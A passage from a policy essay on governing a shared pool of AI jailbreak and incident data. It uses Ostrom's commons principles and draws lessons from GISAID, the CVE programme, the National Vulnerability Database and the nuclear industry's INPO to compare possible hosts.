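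Repeats will be rare, so one lab's count could fall by chance. Suppose a lab expects six break-ins in about 141,000 test runs, the number Anthropic found, and has only two the next year. If nothing had improved, a result that low would occur about 6% of the time. If five such labs combined their figures and the total fell from 30 to 10, the probability would be below one in 10,000. Both calculations assume that the events are independent. Several may share one cause, as happened at Anthropic, so the real probabilities are higher. Even so, a pool that collects test-run counts from all its members could detect an improvement years before any one lab could.

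## Who makes the rules, who pays and who enforces

A pool can compare failure rates only if every member reports how many tests it ran, so someone needs the authority to require this. The fishing villages and irrigation districts that Elinor Ostrom studied had much the same problem, because someone had to set limits, monitor use and fine people who broke the rules. Her eight design principles, drawn from long-lasting commons, are a useful checklist for a safety pool, although some of them fit badly.

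### Eight principles applied to safety data

1. *Clear boundaries.* Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. A safety pool has to name its members and say which kinds of record each of them may read.
2. *Rules that fit local conditions.* What people may take suits the resource and matches what they put in. Garrido-Merchán calls a commons unstable if members can take without contributing. A rule that suits summaries of near misses would also be far too loose for working jailbreaks.
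3. *A say for those affected.* Most people who live under the rules can help change them. In a pool this would include the researchers who send in jailbreaks as well as the labs that receive them.
4. *Monitoring.* The people who check on users are users themselves or answer to them. A pool's monitors would check that reports arrive, that they are worth reading and that nobody misuses them.
5. *Graduated sanctions.* A first or minor offence brings a small penalty, and later ones bring more. A lab that files late might get a reminder, then a notice to the other members, and then lose access to everything but urgent warnings.
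6. *Cheap, quick dispute settlement.* A researcher who thinks a lab has graded a jailbreak too low needs an answer in days, without hiring a lawyer.
7. *Freedom to organise.* Outside authorities let users make their own rules. For labs, this mostly means knowing that antitrust agencies will tolerate the pool.
8. *Nested layers.* Small groups handle what they know best within a larger system. Labs' security teams could exchange jailbreaks while a national centre warned hospitals and power companies.

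Clear membership, monitoring, graduated sanctions and quick settlement of disputes carry over to AI data sharing fairly easily, though they need money and staff.

The small number of members is a bigger difficulty. Many of Ostrom's commons had dozens or hundreds of users, so the others could expel one and carry on. A pool of six labs may lose a sixth of its reports if one lab leaves, or far more if the leading lab does, so members will hesitate to punish a lab that breaks the rules.

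The third principle also leaves out most of the people an AI accident could hurt. Suppose six labs vote on whether to publish how long each takes to fix a jailbreak. Publication would embarrass the labs, a harm of 1 unit to each, and would benefit customers and the public by a total of 20 units. All six labs would vote against it, despite the net benefit of 14 units. A fishing village that fines its own members rarely has this problem, because the voters are mostly the people who would lose if the fish ran out.

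Graduated sanctions depend on a community being able to survive a first offence. A pool can survive a late report, but it can't take back a leaked jailbreak. It therefore needs two scales of penalties, a mild one for failing to contribute and a much steeper one for handling dangerous records carelessly. Even the steeper penalties apply only after a leak, so the pool has to rely on limiting access to prevent the first one.

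### What studies of digital commons found

Ostrom's principles are well supported for natural resources. A 2010 review by Cox and colleagues of 91 studies of forests, fisheries and similar resources found that the evidence broadly agreed with them. There is less evidence on how well they apply to data. *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (Linåker and Runeson, 2022) compared the principles with three data-sharing projects and with earlier research on Wikipedia and Drupal, an open-source program for building websites. One project shared images and sensor data for self-driving cars, another alarm data from a research facility's control systems, and the third job advertisements and related data in Sweden.

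They found that two principles, clear boundaries and a say for members, hold for data much as they do for a pasture. Dispute settlement, freedom to organise and the nesting of small groups within larger ones also hold, but a digital community has no natural territory, so it has to create its own local groups. The other three, which cover rules of use, monitoring and sanctions, changed more. A pasture needs rules against taking too much, whereas a data project has to encourage people to use the data and add to it. Monitoring and sanctions depend heavily on whoever runs the platform, because that organisation can see who downloads what and can cut off their access.

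People worry about any central host having such power over members. Linåker and Runeson point out that members have some power too, since they can stop contributing or leave and start a rival project. They also found that a neutral host helped where competitors had to work together, as in the road-data and job-market projects, by giving them a forum that none of them controlled for settling disagreements.

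This is a weak test, because the three projects were small and the study compared how they were run, not whether they succeeded. All three also published data that was safe to publish. But they had ways to make sensitive data shareable, such as releasing only older records or removing some fields, and a safety pool could use both.

Frischmann and colleagues drew on a larger set of cases, 15 medical commons and 11 earlier ones, but were still reluctant to give firm advice. The earlier cases had suggested that a trusted leader often holds a commons together. In the medical cases, formal rules or existing professional customs sometimes held it together instead, and the state often played a critical part. The history of GISAID, a database of virus genomes, suggests why it might be unwise for a pool to depend on a trusted leader for long.

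### GISAID

GISAID opened in 2008 for sharing the genetic sequences of influenza viruses, after some countries had become unwilling to share theirs. Indonesia, for example, had stopped sending bird-flu samples to the World Health Organization after an Australian company used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to afford. Laboratories in poorer countries also feared that better-equipped scientists would use their data from open databases to publish first.

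GISAID addressed these fears through its terms of access. Anyone could read the data for free after registering under their real name and accepting three main conditions. Users had to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, make their best efforts to collaborate with them, and not share the data with anyone who hadn't registered. Contributors gave up secrecy but kept a claim to credit, and they had some assurance that GISAID would act against anyone who ignored that claim.

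By 2023 the arrangement had brought in more than 15 million genomes of the covid-19 virus, including some of the first, which Chinese scientists shared through GISAID in January 2020. Governments and companies used the genomes to track new variants and update vaccines. Nobody knows how many would otherwise have gone to an open database, but many of the laboratories had that option and chose GISAID.

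The same terms caused most of the complaints. In early 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking colleagues to put their genomes in fully open databases, partly because GISAID barred users from passing its data to others, which made it hard to publish an analysis that others could check. Researchers also complained that they couldn't find out who made decisions at GISAID, and that it had restricted or cut off their access without a clear explanation.

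The best-known dispute came in March 2023. An international group of scientists noticed that Chinese researchers had uploaded sequences to GISAID from a market in Wuhan where many of the first covid-19 patients had worked or shopped. The group downloaded the data and published an analysis. GISAID temporarily suspended their access, saying they had published before the contributors without making a proper effort to collaborate. The scientists replied that they had offered to collaborate.

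GISAID's rule was reasonable, because contributors would stop trusting GISAID if anyone could publish before them. But the rule's "best efforts" wording is vague, and GISAID wrote the rule, decided who had broken it and imposed the penalty, with no independent body to hear appeals. Ostrom's sixth principle would have required such a body, and an AI pool would need one even more, because a suspended lab could miss a warning.

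The dispute over access has continued. In autumn 2025 GISAID stopped updating the bulk file of coronavirus data that Nextstrain, a widely used project for tracking how viruses evolve, had relied on since early in the pandemic. Nextstrain could still use open data, which cover fewer countries. Some scientists have built an alternative called Pathoplexus, which opened in August 2024 for viruses such as Ebola. Contributors can restrict how others use their sequences for up to a year, after which the data become fully open. Its members elect the board. Pathoplexus is still far smaller than GISAID, so it is not yet clear whether a time limit attracts as many contributors as GISAID's permanent conditions did.

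A temporary exclusive right to publish would suit the outside researchers who contribute to an AI pool. For a few months, only they could publish on their jailbreak, but every affected lab could use it for repairs from the first day.

### The CVE programme

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has numbered publicly known software flaws since 1999, so that scanners, patches and news reports can refer to the same flaw. Anyone can read the list. Software makers and researchers contribute because their customers and colleagues expect a flaw to have a number. MITRE runs the programme and the US cybersecurity agency CISA pays for it. The programme's rules were fairly well known, but its dependence on one contract was a weakness.

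According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), MITRE warned in a letter that its funding would run out on 16 April 2025. CISA extended the contract the night before. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* reports that CISA used an option in the $57.8 million contract that allowed extensions until March 2026. CISA could therefore have prevented the alarm by using the option a few weeks earlier.

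Others had already started to plan without CISA. A few hours before CISA announced the extension, some members of the programme's board announced a CVE Foundation to take over the programme (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). Luxembourg's computer incident centre launched a decentralised numbering scheme (The Stack, *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*). The EU's cybersecurity agency was developing its own system, which is now running.

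A longer arrangement has since replaced the 11-month extension. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that the board learned in January there would be "no funding cliff in March". Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, understood that CISA used to pay for the programme from leftover money and now treats it as a core expense. The Foundation is reconsidering its plans as a result.

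The new contract is secret, even from the board. MITRE has refused one board member's repeated requests for it, citing legal protections. The board only advises MITRE, which makes the final decisions. The programme has more secure funding than in 2025, but it still has only one funder, and the people who depend on it can't see how long the money will last or what CISA expects in return.

Congress may settle some of this. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposed addition to the annual defence bill that would write CISA's role into law. runZero, a security company with an employee on the CVE board, explains that the proposal would open the board to foreign officials, academics and independent researchers. The present board has many American software vendors and no foreign governments. The change would make the board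 more diverse but perhaps less independent, because CISA's director would gain considerable power to choose its members. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that CISA officials welcomed a firmer legal basis but warned against rigid rules.

Secure funding hasn't solved the programme's quality problems either. It had published more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-September, and on 23 September CISA issued a plan to improve their quality. Experts who spoke to Starks for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (2026) liked the plan's aims but doubted some details. One complained that a growing share of entries don't identify the affected software in a form computers can read. Another noted that many of the plan's proposed measures of success could be calculated today, but that nobody publishes them.

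### The database that fell behind

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, shows what can happen when funding stops. It copies each new CVE entry within about an hour. Analysts then add a severity score and a list of affected products, which companies' security tools use to rank repairs.

Until 2024 the analysts mostly kept up. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found two causes of the backlog that followed. CISA did not renew its funding, which had been nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, about half the database's budget. NIST also let its contract for analysts lapse in February 2024, although managers had known since July 2022 that they would need a new contractor. Work almost stopped. NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September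 2024, but it grew from about 13,000 flaws that June to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025.

CISA started its own programme to add the same kind of information, and the two agencies didn't coordinate. They used the same contractor and duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work. The direct waste was only about $200,000, and the loss of trust probably matters more. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General surveyed security professionals who had signed a letter of complaint, and 75% of those who replied said they now relied less on the database. These respondents are unlikely to be typical users, but they are the kind of experts whose cooperation a pool needs.

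The inspectors also tested the severity scores by having two specialists independently score each of 69 software flaws on the standard scale. The specialists fully agreed on only 8, or 12%. NIST replied that its analysts train for months and check each other's work. But jailbreaks are harder to grade than software flaws, which have had a common scale for two decades, so a pool should expect frequent disagreement and budget for people to resolve it.

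In August 2026 NIST opened a public inquiry into modernising the National Vulnerability Database, with 30 questions and comments due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Most of the questions concern automation and AI. Better software would help with the backlog, but it would not ensure that contracts are renewed on time. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST wants to outfit the National Vulnerability Database with AI* (2026) reports that NIST also asked whether organisational structures should change, and that it called the inquiry unrelated to Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse. The US government therefore has a list of flaws, a database that describes them, a second programme that adds some of the same descriptions, and a clearinghouse. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing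 four structural changes to rebuild the whole system.

### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they noticed their mistake in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wanted to warn other plants, but no clear warning went out. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted.

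The companies that owned America's reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year. Plants report unusual events to INPO, whose staff pick out the important ones and tell every other plant what to change. INPO also inspects each plant about every two years, with teams that include staff from rival utilities. Members can read the lessons, and each company gets a detailed report on its own plants. The federal regulator can read those reports but doesn't publish them.

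INPO has no legal power, so it enforces its findings in other ways:

- It grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5, and the companies' chief executives hear how everyone did at a private annual meeting. Few of them enjoy coming last in front of their peers.
- If a company ignores the findings, INPO can go over the managers' heads to the board.
- A mutual insurer that the utilities own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

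The utilities also had unusually strong reasons to care about each other's safety, as the title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, suggests. Another bad accident might have closed every reactor in the country. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of each reactor had to help pay for a serious accident at any other.

This is the strongest form of shared damage in the five-lab model. Inspections also raise p, the chance of catching a lab that withholds a finding. If sharing costs a lab 4, an insurer could cancel that cost by taking 4 off the premium of every lab that shares.

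American reactors became more reliable. A typical one shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by 2000. The regulator tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO can't take credit for all of the improvement.

Peer pressure could also be slow. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In early 1988 INPO finally condemned the company's management to its board, so harshly that the two top executives soon left. INPO's most famous success therefore came after the government had acted, and the board probably would not have listened as closely otherwise.

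INPO's secrecy helped it get candid answers, but people who lived near a plant couldn't find out its grade. The advocacy group Public Citizen spent years trying to get INPO's reports on plant events from the regulator. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled against it, reasoning that companies that volunteer confidential information might stop if the government released it. Secrecy also makes INPO's work hard to check. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's lid. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught it in several years of inspections, and without the grades, outsiders couldn't judge whether INPO had been too lenient.

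Most utilities had a local monopoly and lost nothing when another company's plant ran better, but AI labs compete with each other. A lab that let a rival's engineers inspect its tests would be showing them its next model. An AI pool would therefore have to employ its own inspectors, or borrow people who agree not to return to similar work for a time. Unlike the utilities, labs don't depend on a shared insurer, and the richest could do without insurance. An insurer would gain real leverage only if a law required labs to carry insurance, or made each lab pay towards damage the others cause.

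### Five possible hosts

| Host | Trust | Funding | Independence | Power to sanction | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | High among members, low among critics | Dues, potentially large | Weak, since members pay and vote | Peer pressure and expulsion; more with an insurer's help | Usually little |
| Government agency | Low if the same agency can punish | Taxes, at the mercy of budgets | From labs, but not from politics | Strong if a law provides it | Can be free to all, or classified |
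| Independent non-profit | Depends on its board and rules | Grants and fees, often short-term | Good with several funders | Only what members accept by contract | Its charter can guarantee some |
| University centre | High among researchers | Grants and contracts | Fairly good, unless one sponsor dominates | Almost none, except publication | Good |
| International body | Highest across borders | Member states or companies | From any one country | Weak without a treaty | Varies |

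The best argument for an industry body is that its staff understand the systems and its members can pay. By 2010 INPO had a budget of roughly $100 million, more than thirty times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025. Companies also tend to take criticism more seriously from engineers who run similar plants than from an official. But the members pay the people who grade them, and they can reject rules that would help everybody else, as in the vote on fix times.

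A government agency can require reports from companies that would never volunteer them, and it doesn't need their money. Andersen, in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, argues that CISA should lead the CVE programme, which it has sponsored for over a decade. CISA also promises neutrality between vendors and wants the data to stay free as a public good. According to SecurityWeek, it opposes taking the programme private, and a private owner might well have charged for access to the list. But an agency's priorities can change with its budget, and labs that remember how quickly the government restricted Claude Fable 5 may be wary of sharing data with it. NASA avoided this wariness in aviation because it had no power over pilots.

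The argument for an independent non-profit is that its founders can write the rules from scratch. They can reserve board seats for researchers and the public, accept money from both labs and governments, and bar any one of them from control. Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025) quotes Kent Landfield of the CVE Foundation, who said that the CVE programme "is too important to be vulnerable itself" and wanted an independent home for it. However, GISAID's independence from governments and companies didn't make its decisions any easier to challenge.

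One university centre, CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon, already coordinates the disclosure of software flaws and has done the same for jailbreaks. Researchers who distrust both the labs and the government may be willing to report to it. But it has too few funded analysts, and its only power over a lab that doesn't answer is to publish without the lab's reply.

An international body could include developers that no American host is likely to attract, such as DeepSeek and Mistral. CSO Online quotes a source who says some Europeans don't want to send technical data to a system that the US government funds, and a Chinese lab would presumably be warier still. In 1989, three years after Chernobyl, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to review each other's plants, which is a hopeful precedent. But governments would have to agree on who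 may read a working jailbreak, and some of them require companies to report flaws to the state. An international body would be safer starting with incident summaries and warnings.

No single host does well on every count, so it seems sensible to divide the work, as Ostrom's eighth principle suggests. A non-profit with outsiders on its board could set the rules, hear appeals and publish the figures. CERT/CC could keep receiving jailbreaks. A regulator could require labs to belong to the pool, much as the nuclear regulator backed INPO, without running it or reading everything in it. The main danger, as the NVD shows, is that two bodies may do the same job while neither does another, so each task would need one named owner.

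The non-profit would also need protection against losing a funder. Suppose it costs $10 million a year to run. If a funder that provides half of that leaves, the non-profit needs $5 million in reserve to carry on for a year while it looks for a replacement. If no funder provides more than a fifth, $2 million is enough. The labs could build up this reserve in the first few years, and contracts that require a year's notice would reduce the amount needed.

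The founding agreement should also settle who takes over if the host fails. When the CVE programme was in trouble, others could prepare replacements within days because the whole list was public. A host also has some reason to treat users well if they can copy the data and leave. Nobody could copy a pool of working jailbreaks this way, so its members would depend more on the host than CVE's users do. The agreement could partly make up for this by naming a successor, requiring an encrypted copy that no single organisation can open, and letting a large majority of members, including the outside researchers, move the pool elsewhere.
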